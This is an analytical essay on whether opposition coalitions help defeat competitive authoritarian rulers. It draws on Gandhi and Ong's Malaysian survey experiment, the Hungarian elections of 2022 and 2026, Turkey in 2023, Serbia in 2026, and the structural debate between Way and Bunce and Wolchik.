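Parties also disagree about what they would do with power. In Malaysia, the Islamist PAS and the secular Democratic Action Party (DAP) have allied twice, and both alliances collapsed over the place of religion in politics. In 1999 they agreed to set their core demands aside. PAS then gained control of state governments and pressed for Islamic law, and the DAP left the alliance in 2001.

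Incumbents try to keep such quarrels alive. Before the 2018 election, Najib Razak appeared at several events with the leader of PAS. Candidates and academics told Gandhi and Ong that the ruling coalition had given PAS financial incentives to run in more than 150 of the 222 districts, more than it had ever contested. This claim rests on interviews rather than documents, but the motive is clear enough, since PAS could attract Malay voters who might otherwise have chosen the opposition coalition. The plan's obvious weakness was that PAS also attracted Malays who were leaving Najib's own party.

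A ruler can also use the law against a partner, as the Malaysian authorities did against Mahathir's party. In Turkey, prosecutors asked the Constitutional Court to close the pro-Kurdish HDP, so in 2023 its candidates ran for parliament under another party's name.

Elvin Ong gives two conditions for an alliance in 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Dr Elvin Ong* (2023), an interview about opposition parties in East and Southeast Asia. The parties must think that the regime is vulnerable and that they need one another to win. A party that expects the ruler to win anyway can instead compete to be the largest opposition party, and one that expects to win alone has no reason to share the government. The first condition also makes the effect of coalitions hard to measure across countries, because parties unite most readily against rulers who already look weak.

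### Would voters accept a partner they dislike?

Party leaders can sign a pact that their voters then ignore. Gandhi and Ong tested this in Malaysia between 14 August and 25 September 2017, about eight months before the election. The opposition coalition, Pakatan Harapan, had not yet named its candidate for prime minister. Its two member parties furthest apart were the DAP and Mahathir's Bersatu. The DAP, whose voters are mostly Chinese and Indian, wants equal treatment for all ethnic groups. Bersatu defends the economic and educational privileges of Malays and admits only Malays and indigenous people as full members.

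Interviewers reached people on the Malaysian peninsula by telephone. After setting aside supporters of the ruling coalition, Gandhi and Ong had 2,195 opposition supporters, of whom 1,277 favoured one of Pakatan's parties and 918 favoured PAS. All of them first heard that the ruling coalition would certainly win if Pakatan's four parties ran separately, and said how likely they were to vote for Pakatan. Some background questions followed. Then each person heard one of three messages, chosen at random:

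- The control group (716 people) heard that Pakatan might win enough seats to govern if it stayed together.
- A second group (736) heard the same, and also that the DAP would have the most seats in the coalition, so the DAP's leader would be prime minister.
- A third group (743) heard the same about Bersatu and its leader.

Everyone then said again how likely they were to vote for Pakatan.

At the start, more than 90 percent of the supporters of Pakatan's parties intended to vote for the coalition, and over 95 percent of respondents thought it important for the governing party to change from time to time. But when Bersatu's supporters heard that the DAP would lead the government, the share of them willing to vote for Pakatan dropped by 32 percentage points. After adjusting for changes in the control group, this drop was 30 points larger than among supporters of the other Pakatan parties.

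The reverse message did much less harm. DAP supporters who heard that Bersatu would lead became an estimated 8 points less willing to vote for Pakatan relative to other parties' supporters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gandhi and Ong attribute the contrast to the other parties on the ballot. Malay voters who disliked the DAP could return to the ruling party or choose PAS, but DAP voters who disliked Bersatu had no better alternative because the ruling coalition's Chinese and Indian parties had lost most of their credibility.

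Another possible explanation is that supporters of a small new party might resent a large partner. But Amanah was also small and new, and its leaders were on good terms with the DAP. When respondents heard about a DAP prime minister, support for the coalition held up better among Amanah's supporters than among those of the other member parties. Ethnic prejudice is harder to rule out, and Gandhi and Ong don't rule it out. They argue that prejudice alone should have driven away DAP voters too, but prejudice need not be equally strong on both sides, and a prejudiced DAP voter would still have lacked an alternative.

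The 30-point estimate is also less precise than it looks. Bersatu's supporters made up 24 percent of the Pakatan supporters in the sample, or about 100 people per message, and fewer than 6 percent of the people contacted took part. The answers also show who would leave the coalition, but not which of them would vote for the ruler instead of staying home or choosing PAS. In the arithmetic above, each person who leaves and votes for the ruler hurts the coalition twice as much as one who leaves and doesn't.

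Pakatan's leaders seemed to understand the danger. Their pact of January 2018 gave the top two posts to Malay Muslims, Mahathir and Wan Azizah. It was the first time a Malaysian opposition had named its top ministers before an election. The DAP took neither post, though it had won more seats than any other opposition party in 2013. This made sense because the DAP's supporters were the ones who would still vote for its partners' candidates.

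Gandhi and Ong calculate that if 30 percent of Bersatu's voters had deserted, Pakatan would have lost between 5 and 12 of the 40 seats it took from the ruling coalition. They conclude that it would have lost the election, since it won 113 seats and needed 112. But this overlooks the eight seats won by its ally Warisan. With those, Pakatan would have fallen short of a majority only if it had lost ten or more seats. The pact was still probably worth having. *Opposition in transition* (2019), which compares Malaysian coalitions over seven elections, traces the 2018 result to long-term social and economic change but calls the strong coalition ultimately decisive.

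### Two coalitions that lost

Hungary's 2018 election gave the opposition good reason to think it could win by uniting. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had won 91 of the 106 single-seat districts with a little under half of the national vote, against divided opponents. For the election of 3 April 2022, six opposition parties therefore agreed on one candidate in every district and one national list, and held primaries to choose the candidates. Péter Márki-Zay, the conservative mayor of a small southern city, won the primary for prime minister.

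In Hungary's 2022 election, Fidesz beat the united opposition by 54.1 percent of the vote to 34.4, and by 135 seats to 57. The same parties had won about 46 percent on separate lists in 2018, and they received roughly 700,000 fewer votes when they ran together.

Part of the explanation is the kind of desertion that Gandhi and Ong found in Malaysia. The six parties included Jobbik, which began on the far right and had won 19 percent in 2018, and the Democratic Coalition of Ferenc Gyurcsány, a former Socialist prime minister whom many Hungarians detested. Jobbik voters who couldn't support Gyurcsány could turn to Fidesz or to Our Homeland, a far-right party that former Jobbik politicians had founded. Our Homeland entered parliament that year with 5.9 percent of the vote.

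The coalition also rarely campaigned outside the major cities, although Orbán's majorities came from the villages. Scheppele (2026), in *How Viktor Orbán Loses*, observes the same pattern in earlier elections. Then Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks before the vote. Orbán said he would keep Hungary out of the war and warned that the opposition would drag it in. Families had also just received income-tax refunds, and pensioners an extra month's pension.

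Fidesz won more than 50 percent of the vote, so the opposition parties would have trailed even if all their voters had backed the same candidates. Better coordination could have won them some more districts, but not enough to change the government.

Turkey's opposition came much closer in May 2023. Six parties, from the secular CHP to the Islamist Saadet, had negotiated a joint programme for about a year, but only ten weeks before the vote did they settle on a presidential candidate, the CHP's leader Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, who had lost a string of elections to Erdoğan's party. Meral Akşener of the nationalist İYİ Party wanted the mayor of Istanbul or Ankara instead, because both did better in polls. She walked out and returned three days later, after the others promised to make the two mayors vice-presidents. The leaders of the other five parties were also to be vice-presidents. Istanbul's mayor,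 Ekrem İmamoğlu, would have been a risky candidate, because a court had convicted him in December 2022 of insulting election officials and he faced a political ban if he lost his appeal.

The HDP stood aside for Kılıçdaroğlu as it had for İmamoğlu in 2019. The opposition could not win without HDP voters, but their support allowed Erdoğan to tell nationalists that the opposition was working with terrorists.

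Erdoğan won 49.5 percent in the first round, Kılıçdaroğlu 44.9 and Sinan Oğan, a nationalist, 5.2. The formula for standing aside also applies to a runoff, where the rules eliminate the third candidate. Kılıçdaroğlu trailed by 4.6 points, so he needed *t* − *d* among Oğan's voters to be about 0.9, unless turnout changed in his favour. Those voters were unlikely to give him that margin. He tried to win them by suddenly taking a hard line on refugees, but Oğan endorsed Erdoğan, who won the runoff by 52.2 percent to 47.8.

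Unity may well have helped, since Erdoğan had won in the first round in 2018 against several opposition candidates. But by 2023 the coalition had nearly all the voters that parties could deliver, and its leaders could not bargain for the rest, who supported Erdoğan. Wage and pension increases and overwhelming television coverage helped him keep those voters despite inflation above 40 percent and a slow response to the February earthquakes. The margin was small enough that a better candidate might have taken the missing two or three points from him, but this is impossible to know.

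### Hungary, 2026: one challenger instead of six

Péter Magyar had belonged to Fidesz for twenty years before he publicly broke with it in early 2024. In that June's European Parliament election, Fidesz won 44.8 percent of the vote, Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 29.6 percent, and the Democratic Coalition and its allies won 8 percent. European elections are proportional, so Hungarians could vote for Magyar without fear of helping Orbán. The election served as an unplanned primary by showing which opposition party was strongest.

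Magyar did not invite the older parties into a coalition. According to Végh's *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, he deliberately set out to become the single dominant challenger because Hungary's electoral system disproportionately rewards the strongest party. Some smaller parties then stood aside to avoid splitting the vote, including Momentum, a liberal party from the 2022 coalition. The Democratic Coalition ran anyway, but bne IntelliNews's *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026) reports that the smaller parties that ran failed to clear the parliamentary threshold.

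Magyar spent most of two years in the countryside, sometimes holding rallies in six or eight villages a day. Orbán's broadcasters gave him no airtime, so he reached voters there in person and on social media. Nearly all village mayors were loyal to Fidesz. According to Scheppele, some of them bought votes or threatened to withhold state benefits from people who might desert the party. Magyar talked mostly about corruption, failing public services and the economy, and avoided subjects that divided his potential voters, such as gay rights.

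On 12 April 2026 Tisza won 53.2 percent of the list vote and Fidesz 38.6, on a turnout of almost 80 percent, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report*. Tisza's 141 seats were 71 percent of the total. D&T's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority* (2026) gives the breakdown by type of seat:

| | List vote | District seats (of 106) | List seats (of 93) | Total (of 199) |
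|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 53.2% | 96 | 45 | 141 |
| Fidesz | 38.6% | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Our Homeland | 5.6% | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Almost all of Tisza's bonus came from the districts. Each Hungarian has one vote for a district candidate and another for a party list, and the candidate with the most votes wins the district, even without a majority. Tisza won 55 percent of the district vote and 91 percent of the districts. Fidesz had benefited from the same effect for years. In 2014 it won two-thirds of all seats with 45 percent of the list vote.

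The list seats reduced Fidesz's losses. Parties share these seats in proportion to their list votes plus certain votes left over from the districts. A losing candidate's party adds all of that candidate's votes to its list total. Under a rule that Orbán's government introduced, the winner's party also adds the votes that the winner didn't need. If Tisza won a district by 24,000 votes to 18,000, for example, Fidesz added 18,000 to its list total and Tisza added 5,999. Because Fidesz lost 96 districts, it added enough losing votes to get 45 percent of the list seats with 38.6 percent of the list vote.

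The most notorious part of the system is the rule for winners, known as winner compensation. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* reports Political Capital's finding that Tisza would have won a two-thirds majority even without it.

If the three parties in parliament had shared all 199 seats in proportion to their list votes, Tisza would have had about 109, so it would have governed under almost any rules. Orbán's rules gave it about 32 more, which took it past the 133 votes needed to amend the constitution. His rules had always carried this risk, because a system that exaggerates the largest party's lead protects a ruler only while his party is the largest. Votes in the countryside counted for more, and Scheppele describes a tipping point there beyond which the extra seats would go to whichever party had displaced Fidesz.

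It is hard to say how much the smaller parties helped Tisza by standing aside. Tisza was more than 18 points ahead in the district vote, so a liberal party with 3 or 4 percent would hardly have kept Orbán in office. But it might have denied Magyar the constitutional majority, which he had by only eight seats. Tisza won three districts only after officials counted the late ballots.

### Serbia, 2026: the parties make way for the students

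In Serbia the newcomer was a protest movement. Students began demonstrating after a concrete canopy at the Novi Sad railway station collapsed in November 2024, killing 16 people. They blamed the collapse on corruption. After nearly two years of protests, they formally entered the early parliamentary election, as ABC News's *Serbia's protesting youth formally join race challenging Vucic before next month's election* (2026) reports. Their opponent, Aleksandar Vučić, had dominated the country for more than a decade.

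The opposition parties did not all stand aside for the students at once. The Democratic Party had supported the students from the beginning. The liberal Movement of Free Citizens first preferred a pact, saying it would run only if all the parties in the two main opposition groupings ran together. When they didn't, it backed the students, and so did the Green–Left Front, according to *PSG i ZLF podržavaju Studentsku listu* (2026), a report from the weekly *Vreme*. Three other parties, the Party of Freedom and Justice, Serbia Centre and Solidarity, had announced on 8 September that they would run together.

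The most striking withdrawal came a week later from Narodna Srbija, a coalition of the People's Movement of Serbia, New Face of Serbia and the Ecological Uprising, which had already collected 10,500 signatures and submitted its own list. It announced its withdrawal on the evening of 15 September, when the election commission unanimously confirmed the Student List, which had 69,099 signatures. Federalna's *Oporbene stranke u Srbiji odustaju od svojih izbornih lista* (2026) reports that the coalition's best-known leader, Miroslav Aleksić, argued that the opposition could fight Vučić only "in a referendum atmosphere" and as a single front. He also said that no vote against the regime should go to waste, according to Primorske novice's *Del srbske opozicije pred volitvami umaknil svoje kandidate in podprl študente* (2026). A partner in the coalition offered the students its election observers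 and other resources. The Student List already had its 250 candidates by then, so Narodna Srbija can hardly have withdrawn in exchange for places on it.

DTT-NET's *Dozens of Serbia opposition parties and movements decide not to run* (2026) reported that 15 parties and movements decided that day not to run, despite the "dozens" in its headline. Some of their motives were probably less selfless than their statements suggested. Srđan Milivojević of the Democratic Party said that anyone who stayed outside the students' camp was helping Vučić, knowingly or not. After that, a small party that ran risked a humiliating result and the blame for a defeat.

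Serbians voted on 25 October, and again on 1 November at 53 polling stations where the authorities had annulled the results. In the final results, reported in Federalna's *RIK objavio konačne rezultate izbora u Srbiji* (2026), the Student List won 2,354,417 votes and 140 of the 250 seats. Vučić's list won 1,731,323 votes and 103 seats, and five national minority lists won the other seven seats. Turnout was about 69 percent. Vučić had conceded on election night, according to RFE/RL's *Vucic Concedes Electoral Defeat, Setting Stage For New Era Of Serbian Politics*.

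The students won 53.7 percent of the valid vote, almost the same share as Tisza. They got 56 percent of the seats, compared with Tisza's 71 percent, because Serbia elects its whole parliament by proportional representation in a single national district. Splitting the vote hurts the opposition less under this system. An opposition party with 5 percent would have entered parliament and could have joined a government with the students. Only votes for lists below the 3 percent threshold would have been wasted.

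By a rough calculation, the students would have lost their majority only if lists that failed to enter parliament had taken nearly half a million of their votes, or about 11 percent of all valid votes. The parties that withdrew probably would not have wasted that many. The clearest waste was on the government's side, where Ivica Dačić's Socialists, who had governed with Vučić's party for years, ran on their own and won no seats with 94,766 votes.

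So the withdrawals probably mattered more for the campaign than for the seats. They turned the election into the referendum Aleksić wanted, a choice between Vučić and the students, and Vučić couldn't spend the campaign attacking opposition politicians whom many voters already distrusted.

### Coordination or a fresh start?

On one reading of these elections, it matters that the ruler's opponents vote together, but it hardly matters how they come to do so. Opposition voters had one obvious choice in Malaysia, Istanbul and Hungary, but for different reasons. Malaysia's parties signed a pact and divided the districts. In Istanbul, the HDP simply didn't run. In Hungary, the voters united first, in the 2024 European election, and some of the parties then accepted the result.

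But Hungary's opposition voters also had one obvious choice in 2022. The opposition was more fully coordinated that year than in 2026, when the Democratic Coalition ran against Tisza, and it did far worse. Coordination can help a majority that already opposes the ruler to win, but Hungary had no such majority in 2022.

The other explanation is that oppositions win through newcomers who aren't blamed for earlier governments and defeats. Hungary offers an unusually good comparison because both elections had the same ruler and nearly the same electoral system. The six-party coalition received about 1.95 million list votes, and Tisza received 3.39 million. Even if all the coalition's voters had moved to Tisza, more than 1.4 million of Tisza's votes would still have come from elsewhere. Fidesz lost about 600,000 votes between the two elections, and about 700,000 more people cast a valid vote.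 These net changes don't show how individuals voted, but Tisza clearly won over many people the coalition had not.

Voters who are tired of the ruler but can't stand the old opposition may stay at home or keep voting for the ruler. A newcomer gives them someone else to vote for. Each voter who switches from the ruler to the challenger changes the margin by two votes, while a small opposition party that stands aside gains the challenger at most one vote per supporter.

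Still, the comparison between 2022 and 2026 doesn't isolate the newcomer's effect. Végh also points to economic stagnation, government failures and Fidesz's loss of younger voters. Orbán was a weaker opponent in 2026 and had no new war to campaign on. People are also more likely to remember newcomers that succeed, since a new party that wins 2 percent and dissolves rarely becomes a case study.

The other victories also suggest that a challenger need not be untainted. Mahathir had jailed his own deputy, Yushchenko had been Kuchma's prime minister, and the parties that beat Mečiar had already governed Slovakia once. Magyar came from inside Fidesz and was free of blame only for the old opposition's record. His background probably helped him with the former Fidesz voters he needed, and Mahathir's background similarly appealed to rural Malays.

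Márki-Zay fits this reading least well. He was also an outsider, a conservative who belonged to none of the six parties and had beaten their politicians in an open primary. But a vote for him in 2022 was also a vote for a list that included Gyurcsány's party, and having a new leader did not stop people from seeing the unpopular alliance behind him.

The cases favour the first reading, with a large qualification. In contests for a presidency or single-seat districts, most of the ruler's opponents must back the same challenger. A coalition is one way to achieve this, and it works when the partners' voters can tolerate one another or have no acceptable alternative. When a partner repels more voters than it brings, the alliance loses votes by including it, and a newcomer who leaves the old parties out will do better. Hungary in 2022 and 2026 fits this account well. Turkey fits it less well, because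 Kılıçdaroğlu could not have come close without the Kurdish voters whose support Erdoğan used against him.

Opposition parties can always negotiate with each other, but they can't count on finding a leader like Magyar. Relying on one person also gives the ruler a single target. Scheppele recounts how Orbán's state-security services infiltrated Magyar's campaign and how a prosecutor loyal to Orbán tried to charge Magyar over a phone he was said to have thrown into the Danube after a brawl. The prosecution failed because Magyar was a member of the European Parliament, which refused to lift his immunity. If it had agreed, Tisza might have entered the election without its leader, and several of the parties that could have replaced Tisza had already decided not to run.

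## Do coalitions cause these victories, or do weak rulers?

United oppositions win more often than divided ones, but that doesn't show that uniting helped them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Bet on Big-Tent Opposition Electoral Coalitions to Defeat Democratic Backsliding* (Feldman and McCoy, 2024) examined 448 elections for president or prime minister between 2013 and mid-2023 and found 80 in which the opposition faced a leader or party that had been eroding democracy. In those elections, full coalitions succeeded 50 percent of the time, and oppositions with no coalition succeeded 23 percent of the time. If parties formed coalitions mostly where the ruler was going to lose anyway, the same gap would appear even if the coalitions had achieved nothing.

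In Feldman and McCoy's data, oppositions that united only in part, for example into several rival blocs, won 13 percent of the time, less often than those that did not unite at all. This fits badly with the idea that unity wins elections, but it is more likely due to the small number of cases than to partial coalitions putting voters off without uniting them. Most of the 80 oppositions formed no coalition, and Feldman and McCoy name only five full coalitions that won, in Brazil, Sri Lanka, the Gambia, the Maldives and Honduras.

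### Winning an election or liberalizing a country

An earlier study, *Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes* (Howard and Roessler, 2006), made coalitions central to this research. Howard and Roessler asked why some unfair elections produce a "liberalizing electoral outcome", meaning a considerably less authoritarian government. According to Brownlee, they counted an outcome as liberalizing if two ratings both improved in the election year: the country's Polity score, by at least three points on a scale from −10 to 10, and its Freedom House rating for political rights, by at least one step on a seven-step scale.

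Howard and Roessler combined a statistical comparison of countries with a case study of Kenya. The strongest predictor of a liberalizing outcome was the opposition's decision to form a coalition. Such an outcome was also more likely when the ruling party's candidate was not the sitting leader. Both conditions held in Kenya in 2002, when the opposition had united and President Daniel arap Moi was not running again.

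Kenya also shows the problem with using a democracy rating from the year of victory. The rating reflects the hopes of that year, but Kenya's new president soon began packing the election commission. Wahman (2012), in *Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election*, tested the claim on 251 authoritarian elections in 86 countries between 1973 and 2004. Coalitions won more often, but the improvement in democracy was short-lived and depended on the opposition winning. Democracy ratings tend to rise whenever a ruling party loses, which Wahman calls an "alternation effect", so researchers who use them can mistake a change of government for a change of regime. This leaves the narrower claim that coalitions help to remove rulers, which is the one that matters here.

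Even the narrower claim probably doesn't hold everywhere, because a coalition can't do much where the authorities decide the result in advance. In *Elections and Democratization in Authoritarian Regimes*, Donno (2013) studied elections from 1990 to 2007 and separated competitive regimes from hegemonic ones, where the ruler cannot lose. She found that opposition coalitions and international conditionality (foreign governments making aid or membership depend on democratic conduct) both made democratization more likely, but only where the incumbent was already relatively weak.

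*When you come at the king* (Samet 2024) used a finer measure than victory or defeat and found that coalitions are associated with stronger opposition performance across countries. This makes it less likely that the whole pattern comes from a few famous wins, but it does not answer the objection that parties unite when they are already doing well. A strong result that falls short of victory can also provoke a crackdown.

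### How a useless coalition could look effective

In a hypothetical set of 100 elections, 40 have a weak ruler, who loses half the time, and 60 have a strong ruler, who loses one time in ten. Nothing the opposition does, including forming a coalition, changes these odds. But party leaders can tell which rulers are weak and are much more willing to unite against them.

| | Elections with a coalition | Opposition wins | Elections without one | Opposition wins |
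|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ruler | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Strong ruler | 10 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 16 (40%) | 60 | 10 (17%) |

Coalitions appear to more than double the opposition's chances, which is about the size of the gap in the Carnegie figures.

Party leaders do seem to behave this way. *Offices and policies* (Wahman 2011), a study of 111 competitive authoritarian elections, found that coalitions were more likely when conditions already favoured an opposition victory and when the opposition parties had a policy agenda distinct from the government's. Both mattered more than the electoral system. Wahman's dissertation, *Uniting Against Autocrats* (2012), explains the reasoning of party leaders in Kenya, where parties represent ethnic groups more than programmes. If the president looks safe, a party leader gains little by joining a coalition. If he runs alone, he remains his group's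 main spokesman and can still win the local seats where its members live. Joining makes sense only when victory looks possible and the senior partner's promise to share power is believable.

The bias can also make coalitions look less effective than they are, because oppositions tend to unite in the hardest contests. Feldman and McCoy found that no opposition formed a full coalition where press freedom was still satisfactory, while one in seven did where it was problematic and one in four where it was difficult or worse. Full coalitions formed in about a tenth of the elections where democracy had eroded mildly and in a third of those where it had eroded severely. No opposition, united or not, won in the severe group, which consisted of Belarus, Hungary, Tunisia, Turkey and Venezuela. Outside that group, oppositions with a broad coalition won about three times as often as those without one,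 a bigger advantage than in the full sample.

These findings are compatible. Parties seem to unite when they fear what another term would bring and still think they can win, so nobody can say whether the raw gap overstates or understates the effect of coalitions.

Researchers usually address this problem by comparing elections in which the rulers were equally weak. Donno does this roughly by dividing regimes into competitive and hegemonic, and Feldman and McCoy do it by dividing cases by severity. But rulers in the same category can differ enormously in popularity, and how far democracy has eroded under a ruler is a poor guide to how many people would vote for him. Party leaders can also read polls, hear gossip from the ministries and notice who is distancing themselves from the ruling party. Researchers who rely on growth rates and past election results miss some of the weakness that these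 leaders see, so they will always credit some of its effect to the coalition. Wahman reports evidence of this problem in his own data, but the problem remains. Howard and Roessler's case study of Kenya can help explain how a coalition might help to win an election, but a single case isn't enough to establish how often the ruler's weakness came first.

Gandhi and Ong's survey experiment in Malaysia avoids the problem because it randomly assigned the message each respondent heard. It therefore shows that a coalition's terms can change how people say they will vote, independently of the ruler's weakness. It doesn't show that forming a coalition brings down governments.

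### The structural explanation

Levitsky and Way think most of this research focuses on the wrong causes. In *Competitive Authoritarianism* they follow 35 regimes that were or became competitive authoritarian between 1990 and 1995. Regimes with high linkage, their term for dense economic, political and social ties to the United States and Western Europe, democratised. Where linkage was low, the outcome depended on how well organised and cohesive the ruling party and the state were. Rulers with strong organisations stayed in office, while those with weak ones tended to fall, usually without democracy following.

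In *The Real Causes of the Color Revolutions*, Way (2008) used this argument to criticize the electoral model, the campaign methods that activists took from Slovakia to Serbia, Georgia and Ukraine. He compared the revolutions to several cars pulling into a petrol station one after another, probably because they have run out of petrol rather than because the drivers are copying each other.

According to Way, rulers in Central and Southeastern Europe fell under overwhelming Western pressure. Part of this pressure came from the prospect of joining the European Union. Authoritarian abuses threatened a country's future prosperity, so rulers who committed them lost support among voters and insiders. Way thinks this may be why Mečiar never tried to steal an election outright. In Serbia, sanctions and NATO bombing deprived Milošević of money for patronage and state salaries. By 2008 no authoritarian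 regime in Central and Southeastern Europe had survived, whereas nearly half of those in the former Soviet Union had.

This argument also has a reverse-causation problem, because the West might build closer ties with countries that are already becoming democratic. Way replies that geography mattered more than how democratic a country was. In 1993 the EU offered Romania the prospect of membership, even though observers then considered Belarus, Russia and Ukraine more democratic.

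Further east, Way looks for at least one of three sources of strength: a ruling party held together by more than patronage, a security force that has won a major conflict (as Armenia's did in Nagorno-Karabakh), or control of the economy. In Belarus the state ran about 80 percent of the economy and kept much of the population on short-term work contracts, so people who joined the opposition could lose their livelihoods. Most of the activists Way met there had no job or lived from petty trade.

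Belarus is also his best evidence against the electoral model. In 2006 the main opposition leaders put aside their ambitions and backed one candidate, Alyaksandr Milinkevich. They had a youth movement with Serbian advisers, used a campaign colour and humour, and set up a protest camp after the fraudulent count. President Lukashenka was never in danger. A year earlier, Kyrgyzstan's opposition had followed the model much less closely and driven out its president. In 2004 and 2008, Armenia's opposition deliberately copied Georgia's and failed both times.

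Brownlee's study supports Way on one point. Competitive elections did not make a regime more likely to fall, but the kind of ruling group mattered. With other factors held equal, he estimates that the odds of falling were less than half as high for single-party regimes as for regimes built around one person. Brownlee concludes that the cohesion of the ruling elite determines whether competitive authoritarianism lasts. However, the regime falls he counted include coups and revolutions, and he did not test the effect of coalitions.

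### Bunce and Wolchik's reply

The *Journal of Democracy* published Way's article and, in January 2009, several replies. Bunce and Wolchik (2009), in *Debating the Color Revolutions*, accepted that structure makes some regimes more vulnerable than others. Their main objection was that very weak regimes can last a long time, so weakness cannot fully explain why one falls.

Way argued that observers had predicted the breakdowns in Georgia and Ukraine years in advance, though not their exact timing or course. Georgia's President Shevardnadze had seen his party largely disintegrate by early 2002. In Ukraine that year, President Kuchma's approval rating was in single digits and Yushchenko's bloc came first in the parliamentary election. These were good reasons to expect trouble for both rulers, but they did not ensure defeat. Kuchma's chosen successor still received 44 percent in the repeat runoff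 of December 2004, after the fraud had been exposed. The opposition had to win more votes than that, and Bunce and Wolchik are right that Way says little about how it did so.

They also argued that the elections in Slovakia, Serbia and Ukraine were so close that the opposition's efforts decided the results. This is convincing for Serbia, where the corrected count put Koštunica a quarter of a percentage point above the majority he needed to avoid a runoff. It is less convincing for Slovakia. Mečiar's party and the largest opposition list finished almost level, but the four opposition lists would have lost their joint majority only if they had won at least 18 fewer seats.

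Bunce and Wolchik credit cooperation between opposition parties, civic groups and foreign democracy promoters, but Way's figures for Ukraine make the foreign share look small. Yushchenko's campaign cost an estimated $100 million or more, most of it from Ukrainian businessmen, and foreign money made up about 2 percent of the youth movement Pora's resources.

Scholars also disagreed about the role of protest. Way observed that crowds in the tens of thousands brought down Shevardnadze, while between 100,000 and 200,000 Armenians failed to remove their president in 1996. Mark Beissinger, who studies protest movements, replied in another of the *Debating the Color Revolutions* essays that authoritarian weakness alone cannot explain the contingencies of getting people to mobilise. Both can be right, because getting people into the street and getting the police to step aside are separate problems.

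Some autocrats are popular, a point raised in another contribution to the *Journal of Democracy* (2009) debate. This may be the most serious omission on either side. A ruler whom most people want to keep doesn't need a strong party or a divided opposition. Way had already conceded that his account left out popularity and economic crisis.

Way's reply (2009), also in *Debating the Color Revolutions*, accepted that contingent factors had helped mobilise oppositions and defeat incumbents, but maintained that imitation of foreign examples was only one of them and not necessarily the most important. By then the two sides disagreed mainly about how much each factor mattered. *Defeating Dictators* (Bunce and Wolchik 2010) compared eleven elections in postcommunist competitive authoritarian regimes between 1998 and 2008, of which the opposition won five. A related essay, *Democratization by Elections?*,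 says that structure and institutions do not separate the winners from the losers, but that two other factors may. These are the regime's vulnerability, which is Way's explanation, and whether the opposition carried out the electoral model.

Eleven elections are too few to separate the effect of coalitions from that of weak rulers, especially since campaigning is also easier against a vulnerable regime. Donno's result offers the most plausible way to reconcile the two explanations. If coalitions help only against relatively weak incumbents, unity could be useless against Lukashenka in Belarus in 2006 and still help in a country like Serbia.

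Malaysia's 2018 election was a harder test of Way's theory than any his critics had raised. In 2008 Way had listed Malaysia with China and Cuba as countries whose party and state were strong enough to withstand severe crises. Yet its ruling coalition lost the 2018 election and left office, even though the economy was growing and the coalition had not lost a war or control of the state. A theory based on strengths that change slowly can identify rulers who are hard to beat, but it did not predict this defeat.

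### Slumps and defectors

An economic crisis could explain both the opposition's unity and the ruler's defeat, because it makes the ruler unpopular and gives his rivals a reason to cooperate. Brownlee found that regimes were more likely to fall after poor economic growth. According to Way, Bunce and Wolchik themselves think the electoral model is most likely to be decisive when something like an economic crisis has already made a regime vulnerable.

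But rulers can fall without a slump. Ukraine's economy was booming in 2004, and Georgia's was growing strongly when Shevardnadze fell. Growth can even help the opposition if it creates rich people whom the ruler doesn't control. After Ukraine privatised its industry, some of the new owners could afford to back Yushchenko. That kind of backing was nearly impossible in Belarus.

Splits in the ruling elite are harder to separate from coalitions, because the same event often produces both. Almost all the leaders of Ukraine's Orange Revolution had been close allies of Kuchma a few years earlier. The people who overthrew Shevardnadze had been leading figures in his own party. Maithripala Sirisena, who won Sri Lanka's 2015 election with one of the coalitions Feldman and McCoy count as successful, had been the president's health minister until he left to run against him. Mahathir, the most famous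 former leader of Malaysia's ruling party, left it and became the leader of the opposition coalition.

Researchers using a dataset that records only whether a coalition formed will attribute to it the votes brought by defectors from the ruler's camp. They may also get the order of events wrong. Insiders leave when a ruler starts to look weak, and a well-known defector can make a coalition credible to parties that would otherwise have stayed out, which makes the ruler look weaker still. The coalition contributes to the defeat, but so do the events before it, and there may be no good way to separate its share.

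Still, the timing of some splits is evidence against a purely structural view. Way treats defection as a symptom of weak parties, which fits Shevardnadze's party, since it was mostly a patronage machine. But UMNO had governed Malaysia for six decades and was one of the strongest ruling parties anywhere when it split over a corruption scandal, which nobody could have predicted from the party's organisation.

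### What Hungary and Serbia add

Neither of the 2026 winners, Tisza in Hungary and the Student List in Serbia, was a coalition of established parties. Under Feldman and McCoy's definition, which requires a significant share of opposition groups to join an alliance, Hungary in 2026 would count as an election without a coalition, and Serbia probably would too. Adding them to the dataset would raise the success rate of oppositions that did not form a coalition. But in both countries, most opposition voters backed a single list. Tisza received 87 percent of the votes that did not go to Orbán's list, and the Student List received 89 percent of those that did not go to Vučić's. The six-party coalition that lost to Orbán in 2022 received only 75 percent. Researchers studying whether coordination matters should probably measure how concentrated the opposition vote was, as well as whether parties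 formed an alliance.

The two defeats also challenge several findings from earlier data. Feldman and McCoy found no opposition victory after severe backsliding, and Hungary was one of their five severe cases. In October 2023, a few months after their data ended, Poland's opposition had already won after a similar decline. *Electoral Volatility and Regime Survival in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes* (Kim, Bernhard and Hicken, 2022) examined 111 such regimes between 1945 and 2018. Democratization became more likely when the ruling party lost seats and seats also moved between existing opposition parties. Seats won by new parties did not matter as much. Both winners in 2026 were new to parliament, but Kim and colleagues were predicting democratization rather than election victories, so it is too early to tell whether the two cases contradict their finding.

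The evidence from 2026 on linkage, or close ties to the West, is mixed. Such ties did not stop Orbán from building his regime inside the European Union, or Vučić from building his in a country that was negotiating to join. Both eventually lost, as Levitsky and Way would expect of rulers in that region, but only after more than a decade in power. Expecting a ruler to lose eventually does little to help an opposition decide what to do before the next election.

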